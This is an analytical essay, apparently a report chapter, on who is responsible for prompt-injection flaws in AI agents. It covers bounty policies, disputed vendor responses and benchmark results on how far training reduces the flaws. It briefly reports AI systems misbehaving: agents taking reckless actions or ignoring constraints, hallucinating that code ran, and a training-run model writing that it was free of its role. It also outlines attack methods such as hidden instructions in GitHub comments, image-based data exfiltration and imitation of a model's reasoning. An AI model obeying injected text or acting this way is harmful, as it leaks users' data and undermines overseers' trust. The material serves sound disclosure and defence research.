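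These are strong objections to paying for each report. A bounty works best for separate defects that an engineer can fix permanently once someone reports them. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is more like a failure rate. Training may lower it, but no single report leads to a complete fix, so a company that paid for every successful prompt could keep paying indefinitely.

Google doesn't pay bounties for reports of unsafe content, but it still accepts the work of retraining its models, so its refusal to pay doesn't show that someone else is responsible for the flaw. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask researchers to report unsafe content through the feedback buttons in Google's products. These capture details such as the model version, which Google's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

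Reports sent through feedback buttons reach the provider but not deployers, who need the information more when no patch is coming. A company waiting for a software update can expect its exposure to end, but a retailer has to limit what its AI assistant does to allow for a weakness that will remain. A provider can therefore be responsible for reducing and disclosing a flaw even if it is unsuited to a bounty.

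### Changes since August 2025

Google introduced a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, after the Edinburgh data end in August. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google put prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues out of scope because it considers a reward programme the wrong format for content problems. It offered up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in flagship products such as Gemini and Search, and up to $15,000 for attacks that extract sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

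Google pays nothing for a prompt injection by itself, but it can pay a good deal for one that affects a victim. Many attacks of the kind it rewards would begin with an injection, such as OODA Loop's example of a poisoned calendar event that could open smart shutters and turn off the lights. OODA Loop's own summary overlooked the distinction and wrongly described Google as paying for prompt injections and jailbreaks. Paying only for injections that affect a victim also fits Google's security framework, which makes "model consumers" responsible for preventing rogue actions, because Google is the consumer in Gemini and Gmail.

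OpenAI's position changed more. Piao and colleagues had listed it among eight vendors that accepted AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel. In March 2026, it launched a public bounty for safety problems, which covers text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time. The email to the supposed compliance system worked in half of OpenAI's tests, so it would just qualify. An attack that worked one time in five would not qualify, although ten such emails would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

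OpenAI also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. These reports don't have to involve an attacker, so the bounty could cover an agent that deletes a user's files by mistake. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It may pay for flaws outside its list if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so the old objection about fixes still partly applies. The programme covers OpenAI's products, and its examples don't include a customer's agent built on an OpenAI model.

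As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* accepts a prompt injection only if it affects someone other than the attacker. The standard award table offers up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, and up to $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest award it qualifies for, so a prompt injection that exposes data could earn up to $12,000 as information disclosure.

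Microsoft also excludes cases in which the model appears to run a user's code but only hallucinates the output. This exclusion makes sense for a security bounty, because a researcher may wrongly believe that the model ran a dangerous command. But the same behaviour is a real problem in a product whose users rely on the model's account of what it did, and a security bounty is unlikely ever to cover it.

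Anthropic replaced its disclosure programme with a public bounty, and by May 2026 it was sending all new reports there (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic gives an email address for reports about model safety and also runs a separate model safety bounty, which researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

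The private programmes weaken the claim that bounties can't work for jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI can run them because they choose the participants, and OpenAI also concentrates on a few kinds of harm. But because the programmes are confidential, deployers can't read what the researchers found, even though they may be using the same model.

### Flaws in someone else's model

A researcher who discovers the attack on the retailer's assistant may find that the retailer has no security contact, and may have no way of knowing which company's model the assistant uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another firm's model either forward relevant reports to the provider, or name the AI services they use and direct researchers to the right policy.

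Even a researcher who knows the provider may not know where to send the report. Microsoft excludes flaws in OpenAI's model from the Copilot bounty and tells researchers to report them to OpenAI. To follow that rule, a researcher has to work out whether a successful injection is a flaw in the model or in Copilot, usually without access to the internals of either. Often it is a flaw in both, because the model followed the injected instructions and the application didn't prevent the resulting harm.

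Microsoft will probably accept a report that shows harm to another Copilot user. Its programme covers third-party components included in the service, and ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* describes how Microsoft has extended its bounties more widely to third-party code. A report that shows only that the model follows a certain kind of hidden instruction is more likely to go unrewarded. Microsoft would refer it to OpenAI, whose safety bounty requires evidence that an agent took a harmful action or leaked data.

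Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026 excluded flaws in agents that users had created with an insecure design. The exclusion is reasonable, since Microsoft can't redesign a customer's agent, but the researcher then has to find the customer, which may have no way to receive reports.

The gap also affects other companies. If the retailer receives the report, limits the assistant's lookups and tells nobody, its own customers are safer, but the provider never learns that the email worked, and other deployers of the model remain exposed to the same attack. CoSAI asks providers to disclose vulnerabilities, which could close this gap, but not if providers define a vulnerability as they do in their bounties, because the disclosures would then mostly concern their own products.

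### What happens to a report

Written rules don't show how a company handles the reports it receives. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but Piao and colleagues found that the company had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code through its agent. Ten vendors in their sample ran private programmes whose scope outsiders couldn't see. Vendors may also refuse reports that their written rules accept. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to reject reports at its sole discretion.

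In the first year that Google offered rewards for generative AI flaws, Brown and Jaycox report, it received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make changes. That rate was similar to the one for Google's bounties overall, which suggests that staff didn't dismiss AI reports more readily than others. Brown and Jaycox don't separate changes to a product from changes to the model beneath it, so it's unclear whether any of those reports made Google's models safer for other companies to build on.

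## Disputed reports: what vendors did when researchers found injection flaws

When a researcher and a vendor disagree in public, outsiders can see how the vendor handled the report. But these disputes are a biased sample. Researchers have less reason to complain when a vendor fixes a flaw quickly than when it closes their report, and complaints make better news stories. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell protection against the flaws they publicise. Confidentiality agreements keep other disputes private. The cases below are therefore more useful for learning what reasons vendors gave and what happened to the people who used the products than for estimating how often vendors refuse reports. Google's count, in which about one report in six led to a change, is a better guide to how often they do.

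### Coding agents hijacked through GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, can start an AI agent whenever somebody proposes a change (a pull request) or reports a problem (an issue). In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, the security engineer Guan (2026) showed that outsiders could hijack three such agents by writing instructions in titles and comments that the agents read. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. When hijacked, each agent published access keys from the project that used it. The attacks on the first two could begin as soon as the outsider posted. For Copilot, a project member first had to assign the issue to the agent, but the instructions were invisible on the page the member saw.

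The attacks depended on the models, the vendors' software and the customer's settings. All three models followed instructions in a stranger's text. Anthropic's software put the pull request's title straight into the prompt, set no limit on the agent's tools, and left the project's keys where the agent's commands could read them. GitHub had added three defences around Copilot (a filter on secrets, a scan for leaked keys and a limit on outside connections), but Guan got past all of them. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, though Guan notes that some projects override this. The default limits the attack on Anthropic's agent, which came through a pull request, but not the other two, which came through issues.

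Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100, but told him that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google accepted the report and paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report, calling it a known issue that its staff couldn't reproduce. Guan then used the product's own code to show that GitHub had meant to keep those secrets from the agent. GitHub reopened the report, described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and paid $500.

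The vendors made small changes. Google added more instructions to the system prompt, Guan told SecurityWeek for *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. That fix depends on the model following its instructions over the attacker's, which it had just failed to do. GitHub said it was exploring further restrictions. Anthropic blocked the one command that Guan had used to read the keys. Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's agent still works in principle with a different command, though he hasn't tried a full bypass. He would rather Anthropic gave the agent only the tools that a code review needs. Vendors already advise their customers to limit permissions this way, and Anthropic could have done it for all of its customers.

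None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to Lyons (2026) in The Register's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. Anthropic did change its documentation, which now tells customers to use the agent only on trusted pull requests and recommends that a maintainer approve outsiders' contributions before the agent runs. That warning is clear, but customers who installed the agent earlier have no particular reason to reread the documentation. Guan told Lyons he knew that some users had locked their installation to a vulnerable version. Without a CVE, automated scanners don't flag the old version and security teams have no entry to track, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

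### The command-launching design of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and supplies development kits for adding it to applications. With one type of connection, called stdio, the application starts a tool on the same computer by running a command from a configuration file. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the kits run whatever command the configuration contains. If the command doesn't start an MCP tool, the kit returns an error, but only after running the command.

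This is harmless as long as the developer writes the command. But some applications let users fill in the configuration, which may let a stranger run commands on the application's server. OX Security, which sells software security products, ran commands this way on six live services. Its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is much less certain than the 7,374 it confirmed on the public internet.

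Most of these attacks don't need a model to misbehave. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four families of attack, and only one begins with prompt injection, in which hidden text leads a coding assistant to edit its own MCP configuration. Windsurf made the edit without asking the user. The other assistants that OX found to be affected asked at least once, though the user might not know what the edit contained. The dispute is therefore mainly about conventional software, and whether the fault lies in the protocol's kits or in the applications that pass untrusted text to them. Customers' settings added to the exposure. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow, a tool designed for local use, open to the internet.

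Anthropic's reply has circulated in two contradictory versions. The Register printed that the design "does not" represent a secure default. According to OX's full report, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic wrote "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". The "not" appears to be a mistake, because it would make little sense as a defence and OX's own summary also says Anthropic called the design a secure default. Both versions reached the public through OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic itself put on record was "expected".

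ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* carries a second statement, in which Anthropic says there is no valid vulnerability because the user has to approve "the file change". The Register connects this reply to coding assistants' configuration files. The reply is reasonable for those files, but it doesn't cover the servers that OX took over, where no user had to approve anything.

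Other companies that build on Anthropic's kits took the same position. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, told OX that the application's author must check untrusted input. Bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes the core of the argument as flexibility, meaning that a universal standard shouldn't restrict what developers can run. VentureBeat considers Anthropic's strongest technical point to be that filtering the commands would either break the connection or move the malicious part one layer down.

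OX answers with the case of Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers had restricted the configuration to a few permitted commands, but OX got past the restriction in one step by using an option of one of those commands. OX presents this as proof that application developers can't be expected to solve the problem. According to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), one of OX's own proposals was for Anthropic's kits to block high-risk programs by default. But the Flowise case also counts against that proposal, because such a filter can fail in the same way.

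Another of OX's proposals avoids this difficulty by having the kit reject arbitrary commands unless the developer sets a flag marking them as dangerous. The flag wouldn't filter anything, but no developer could expose a server this way without first seeing the warning.

AWS's comparison with SQL injection fits this dispute better than it fits prompt injection. A developer who sets the command in advance, or offers users a short list of complete commands, is safe from the basic attack, so Anthropic can fairly expect developers to do one or the other. But SQL injection declined partly because suppliers improved their defaults, and here the defaults are in the kits. A provider may be excused for a model's susceptibility to hidden text because that is an unsolved problem in machine learning, but this doesn't excuse Anthropic for leaving out a flag.

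Anthropic didn't change the design, but after OX's first report it revised its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's policy now warns that stdio "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't isolate the programs it connects, and makes whoever runs such tools with reduced privileges responsible for isolating them. A proposal within the project, *MCP client security requirements for local server*, would require any application with one-click installation to show the exact command and ask for consent. Anthropic was also no longer the protocol's sole steward. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports that Anthropic gave MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, a month before OX contacted the company.

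Most of the warnings came from OX, which made more than 30 reports to individual projects and listed ten resulting CVEs. Those CVEs cover products built with MCP, but the design that OX considers the root cause has no CVE. A developer whose product isn't on the list would therefore have to find the caution in the security policy.

### EchoLeak and the reports that Microsoft and Google refused

EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files without the user clicking on anything, had a more conventional outcome. The model followed the email's instructions, and Microsoft's application sent the stolen data out in an automatic request for an image at an outside address. Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability in its product, fixed it and issued CVE-2025-32711, which also served as the public warning.

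A few months later, Microsoft rejected a report about much the same method of leaking data. *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, by the security company Checkmarx, describes how Microsoft's Copilot Chat could read an attacker's web page and then leak a secret through an image request. Checkmarx reported this to Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft replied that the attack needed several unusual user actions, didn't reproduce reliably and triggered warnings. It closed the report in November without a fix, but passed the finding to its engineers.

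The two decisions are consistent with Microsoft's severity scale, which depends heavily on whether the victim has to do anything. Checkmarx concedes that getting the agent to read the malicious page can be complicated, so Microsoft could reasonably give the report a low priority. But Microsoft, unlike a user, can change how Copilot Chat displays images, and Checkmarx names two ordinary ways to do it: removing the images or restricting where they may come from.

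Google had already blocked Gemini from displaying images from outside addresses, so Checkmarx showed instead that a link could carry data out if the user clicked it. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and wrote that the risk was too small to track as a security bug. Google removes links it knows are malicious, but an attacker can register a new address. Checkmarx accepted the refusal on the condition that somebody warns users about the risk, which they now have to manage themselves.

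Microsoft also left users to manage the risk described in Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. Tenable, another security company, found in 2025 that the name of a file in a project folder could act as an instruction to GitHub Copilot Chat. The attack didn't always work, and some actions needed the user's approval. Tenable had tested the application, which Microsoft built, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft considered the attack covered by Workspace Trust, a feature that relies on users to decide whether they trust a project, and planned no fix. Programmers therefore had to prevent the attack themselves, though they might not know that a file name could act as an instruction. The only public warning was Tenable's advisory.

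In January 2026, the engineer John Russell disputed Microsoft's view that some Copilot behaviour he had reported was a limitation of AI rather than a vulnerability. He said that rival models such as Claude had resisted the same methods. If a rival can resist an input, obeying it isn't an unavoidable property of language models, and Microsoft could have used a different model or better filters. But the comparison is weak evidence about overall robustness, because an attack developed against one product often fails on another until somebody adapts it, and Guan did get Claude to follow a stranger's instructions.

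### Rehberger's month of reports

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published one report a day in August 2025 about injection attacks on AI products. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first fifteen days of reports, which covered products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and several smaller companies. Every attack began with a model reading hostile text, but what the attacker could do next depended mostly on the application.

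| Product | Weakness | Where it mainly lay | CVE in Willison's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The list of trusted image addresses included a service where anyone can rent space | Application | None |
| Cursor | Diagrams could load images from outside addresses | Application | CVE-2025-54132 |
| Claude Code | Some commands that needed no approval could carry data out | Application | None |
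| GitHub Copilot | The agent could edit its own settings and switch off approvals | Application | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Devin | Nothing stopped injected text from running commands | Application and model | None |
| Google Jules | The underlying Gemini model followed instructions in invisible characters | Model | None |

Rehberger reported the flaws privately before he published. Some vendors fixed them, including the maker of Amp, a coding agent. Willison found that "in an alarming number of cases" the vendor had not fixed the flaw within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed. He thought most of the missing fixes would have made the tool much less useful. For example, a coding agent that can't run commands or reach the internet is safer, but it does less of a programmer's work. Rehberger's posts warned users about the flaws that remained unfixed.

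The application errors in the table are a good argument for the vendors' view that much of the harm can be prevented outside the model. OpenAI shortened a list of trusted addresses without having to retrain anything, though it had written that list itself.

### When the vendor is also the deployer

For each of ChatGPT, Claude Code and Jules, the same company trained the model and built the application. Calling an injection an application-layer problem may be accurate, and it tells engineers where to look for a remedy, but it doesn't shift responsibility to another company. The same is true of three flaws that Oasis Security found in Anthropic's Claude.ai and the related claude.com site. According to Oasis's *Claudy Day*, an attacker could combine them to steal data from a user's past conversations, in an ordinary session with no added tools. Oasis published after Anthropic had fixed the prompt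 injection.

The GitHub agents are a mixed case. Anthropic and Google supplied both the model and the software around it, while each project's maintainers installed the agent and chose who could trigger it. Anthropic can fairly ask maintainers to keep strangers' pull requests away from its agent, but it can't reasonably hold them responsible for the tools it gave the agent by default. With MCP, other companies built the vulnerable applications, so they bear at least part of the responsibility.

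Vendors didn't always fix flaws in their own applications. Microsoft rejected Checkmarx's report about Copilot Chat, and GitHub left its architectural limitation in place. The response seems to have depended more on whether a narrow repair was available and how much the victim had to do than on whose application had the flaw. Both factors favored fixing EchoLeak, since Microsoft could close one route for leaking data and the attack required nothing from the victim. Guan's attack on Anthropic's agent also required nothing from the victim, but a lasting repair would have meant redesigning what the agent was allowed to do.

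### Whether the silence was evasion

Lyons charged in The Register that three large vendors paid for reports of a serious flaw and then did not tell their users about it. One possible reply is that announcing a fix for a single prompt would achieve little and might mislead people. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* made this argument in April 2025, a year before the dispute. It said that when a vendor blocks one prompt, another appears, often on the same day, and that calling the flaw fixed "numbs defenders".

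That is a good reason for Anthropic not to call its blocked command a cure, but a poor reason to publish nothing. mbgsec concludes from it that injection prompts should be made public. It compares them to malware, which security companies share publicly as soon as they can, and argues that keeping a permanent risk secret deprives users of an informed choice. Private reports should be about an agent's architecture, where a vendor may have made a mistake it can correct. Guan's report was about architecture, as he objected to putting powerful tools, secret keys and strangers' text in the same place.

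The vendors' other reply is that some reports assume unsafe settings. This is a fair objection to the larger estimates of how many people are at risk, since GitHub's default protects many projects from the pull request attack and nobody designed LangFlow to be exposed to the open internet. But the people still at risk are those who changed a default or never understood it. They need the warning most, and an advisory could name the setting.

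"Evasion" also implies a motive, which the record doesn't establish. None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions. Anthropic put its warning in public documentation and raised no objection when OX announced that it would publish, so it wasn't trying to keep either problem secret. The Next Web offers a less damning explanation, that the industry has no settled procedure for disclosing flaws in AI agents. Even so, their agents were software, and all three companies knew how to publish a software advisory.

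### CVEs for products, none for models

A flaw can receive a CVE even if it has no complete fix. In OX's summary of its ten CVEs, three products have a patch, one has only a warning to users, and six have neither. Users who learn of a flaw from a CVE can switch off a feature or restrict access while they wait for a patch.

Guan's finding on Anthropic's agent suited the system particularly well because the agent had numbered versions, Anthropic had changed it in response to the report, and some customers were still running the old code. An entry could have stated that the newer version blocks one route and that the wider risk remains. Customers needed that notice more than they needed one for EchoLeak, because Microsoft runs Copilot itself and could fix it for everyone at once.

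All the CVEs in these disputes identify an application or a software component rather than a model. When the weakness comes from the model, as it did with the invisible characters in Jules, other companies that build on the same Gemini model may have the same problem, but a CVE for Jules wouldn't alert them. Willison's summary doesn't list a CVE even for Jules.

A CVE for a model would be awkward to write. Every current model follows hidden instructions some of the time, so an entry recording only that would apply to all of them and never expire. A narrower notice would be more useful. If Google told customers that a particular model reads invisible characters, the retailer with the support assistant could strip them from incoming email the same day.

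## Experiments on the model: how far training reduces the flaws

Deployers can limit what a model can access, but only its provider can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Natanzi and Tang divide the life of a language model system into eight stages, and the first four (data collection, pretraining, safety training and packaging) are usually over before a deployer rents the model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), but Natanzi and Tang list this among the ways a model can lose its safeguards.

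The best evidence of what training achieves comes from experiments that change only the model and keep the task, the surrounding software and the attacks the same. Qu and colleagues found that the same model can overstep far more often in one product than in another, so the software has to stay the same.

### Teaching a model to rank its inputs

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) describes an early, now dated, attempt by OpenAI to train this ability. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text returned by tools. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the task. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, it learned to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. For the retailer's poisoned email, that would mean an ordinary reply about a late parcel. The trained model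 also resisted kinds of attack that were missing from its training examples, so it had learned more than a list of suspicious phrases. However, it also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Adversarial training adds a search for attacks that still work. In its general form, the provider tries to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta, x, a)\right]$$

where $x$ is a task, $a$ is an attack hidden in its material, and $L$ is large when a model with weights $\theta$ obeys the attack. The inner step finds the most damaging attack and the outer step adjusts the weights to resist it. The difficulty is $A$, the set of attacks that the provider manages to search. An attacker can write anything in any language, so a model may do very well against $A$ and badly against something new.

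Zverev and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, tested the underlying ability without any attacker. They gave models ordinary text-processing tasks and inserted a harmless extra request whose answer was easy to spot. In one version the request stood among the instructions, where the model should answer it. In the other it stood inside the text to be processed, where the model should leave it alone. The score was

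$$S = P(\text{ignored inside the text} \mid \text{answered among the instructions})$$

A database using parameterised queries would score 1 by design, but none of the models scored highly. Rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model either helped little or made the model less useful. Those models are old now, but their failure still matters for the argument about cause because nobody was trying to fool them.

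### A public competition against thirteen models

In late 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition in indirect prompt injection. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

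In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had a normal job and the attacker wrote one piece of the material the agent would read. In one, a user asked whether any emails were urgent, and the attacker wrote a marketing email. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed the harmful action and an automated judge found that the agent's reply hid it from the user.

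Every model failed some of the time. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards these rates, and against Gemini in all 37.

Differences in attackers' effort probably don't explain the gap. The competition site hid the models' names, most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to how often attacks on a model succeeded. General ability doesn't explain much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded against Kimi only 4.8% of the time. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and not statistically significant ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$).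 Dziemian and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to a model's family and training recipe.

Training a model to resist injected instructions doesn't guarantee that it will be robust, though. The open-weight models, which outsiders can download, were generally less robust, and they included SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically for this purpose. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper but nobody from Google did, and Google's model came last. Hiding the names protects the attackers' choices from bias, but bias could still affect the choice of scenarios, which AI companies helped design.

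Dziemian and colleagues then replayed the same successful attacks, up to 2,679 of them, against every model. The success rate was 2.5% against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. It was 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had probably improved its training, but the comparison overstates the improvement because some of the attacks had been selected for beating the older model.

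Attacks transferred between models mostly in one direction. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. In one template, the model was told it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes of wording, this template succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in something the large models share, such as the way companies train them to follow instructions. If so, part of the flaw comes from methods common across the industry, and a customer can't avoid it by switching providers.

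The most effective tactic was to imitate the model's private reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. One would expect this from Ye and colleagues' experiments with role tags, in which the style of the text had more influence than its label. Willison describes a related trick from a paper on stealing reasoning traces, in which researchers got one model to reason about sending data to an outside server and then fed its encrypted reasoning to another model. Models were much more likely to follow instructions that arrived this way. After reporting the attacks to the providers, the researchers could no longer run them.

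### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a provider's report on its tests of a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan competition, which had 28 new scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company. For the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the rates were 20.0% for Sol, the most capable, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Sol was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had a rate of 20.8%, so a newer and more capable model isn't automatically more robust.

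Anthropic tested its models without added safeguards, while its competitors' public services may have had some. If anything, this difference favours the competitors. But Anthropic helped build the benchmark and chose to publish the result. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks made on its own models and on open-weight models, to help it improve. Training on those attacks is legitimate and useful to customers, though it may raise a model's score on this kind of attack more than its resistance to other kinds.

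Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier public competition, found success rates near 100% across models. By mid-2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark that came out of it, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Anthropic therefore also runs attackers that refine their text against the test scenarios. It uses Gray Swan's program Shade for coding and for agents that operate a computer's screen, with 200 attempts per scenario, and attacks by professional testers for browser agents, with ten attempts per scenario. These are the rates for models that reason before acting, without added safeguards.

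| Model | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Screen control, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

The coding rate fell more than twelvefold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Some of that may be an artefact, because Shade had been refined on earlier models before Anthropic used it to test the newest ones. But the fall is large in every column, and no deployer could have produced it.

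The table also shows that a customer can't judge how well a model resists attacks from a single benchmark result. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that it had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark, but in a browser, attacks on it succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. Reasoning before acting, which is often a setting the deployer controls, had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 was lower in coding (7.03% against 17.44%) but higher in the browser (31.5% against 17.8%).

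Later system cards report further progress. Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark. Those tests take into account a classifier that can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8, so the rates measure the model and a safeguard together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. It also warns that the model is more likely than previous models to follow certain malicious instructions, and the model refused malicious requests least often of those compared. A provider can evidently improve resistance to injection without improving resistance to misuse.

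### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

The formula used earlier for $k$ independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives an attacker's overall chance of success at these low rates. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance is 10%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance at the 1% rate and 693 at the 0.1% rate. Training that cuts the rate tenfold therefore makes the attacker do ten times the work, but it doesn't keep out an attacker who can automate the attempts.

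Comparing the formula with published results shows that real attempts aren't independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
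| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding attacks by Shade | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% of scenarios |

The reported figures are all lower because successes cluster in the scenarios where a model is weak. Suppose attacks work 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the others. The average success rate is 1%, and the simple formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. In a scenario picked at random, the actual chance is only about 10%, because repetition doesn't help in the other nine. In general, if $p$ varies between scenarios, the average of $(1-p)^k$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, is at least as large as its value at the average $p$, so the simple formula overstates the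 danger of plain repetition.

Attackers can push the risk back up by practising. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had once succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded against the same model again at least half the time. An attacker can rent the model that the retailer uses, test emails on it without the retailer seeing, and send only the one that worked. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, finding that email takes about 200 tries on average, but it may then work against the retailer more than half the time.

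The rehearsal would be less accurate than the competition, because a real attacker would have to guess the retailer's system prompt and tools. Attackers in the competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Correlation between customers' failures also matters. Anthropic points out that one payload in a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If a thousand retailers use the same model, a malicious email that works against one has a good chance of working against many of the others.

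A long run of failed attacks is only partly reassuring. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret, and about 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and equally good, we could be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.05%. Willison took the result as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder, but warned that it doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail. Irarrázaval's system prompt also listed things the assistant must never do on the basis of an email, so the deployer deserves some of the credit.

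### Overstepping and invention without an attacker

Training also affects harmful actions that nobody provoked, but the results are less consistent. Anthropic found that reckless behaviour fell significantly in Opus 5, although the model ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. This is a problem for deployers, because OpenAI's main advice to them on such mistakes is to write clearer policies into the prompt, which helps only if the model follows them. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described that model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its limits. These are the provider's own tests, but they mostly vary the software around the model instead of examining one finished product, so they are better evidence about the model itself.

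Training can also produce odd behaviour that no deployer would see. Willison recounts an OpenAI report on a model that, while still in training, had to summarise its work before continuing. The model added instructions to its summary saying that it was free of its role and did not have to obey companies. OpenAI saw no change in what the model did afterwards. The behaviour was extremely rare and came from a different training run from the one that produced the released model.

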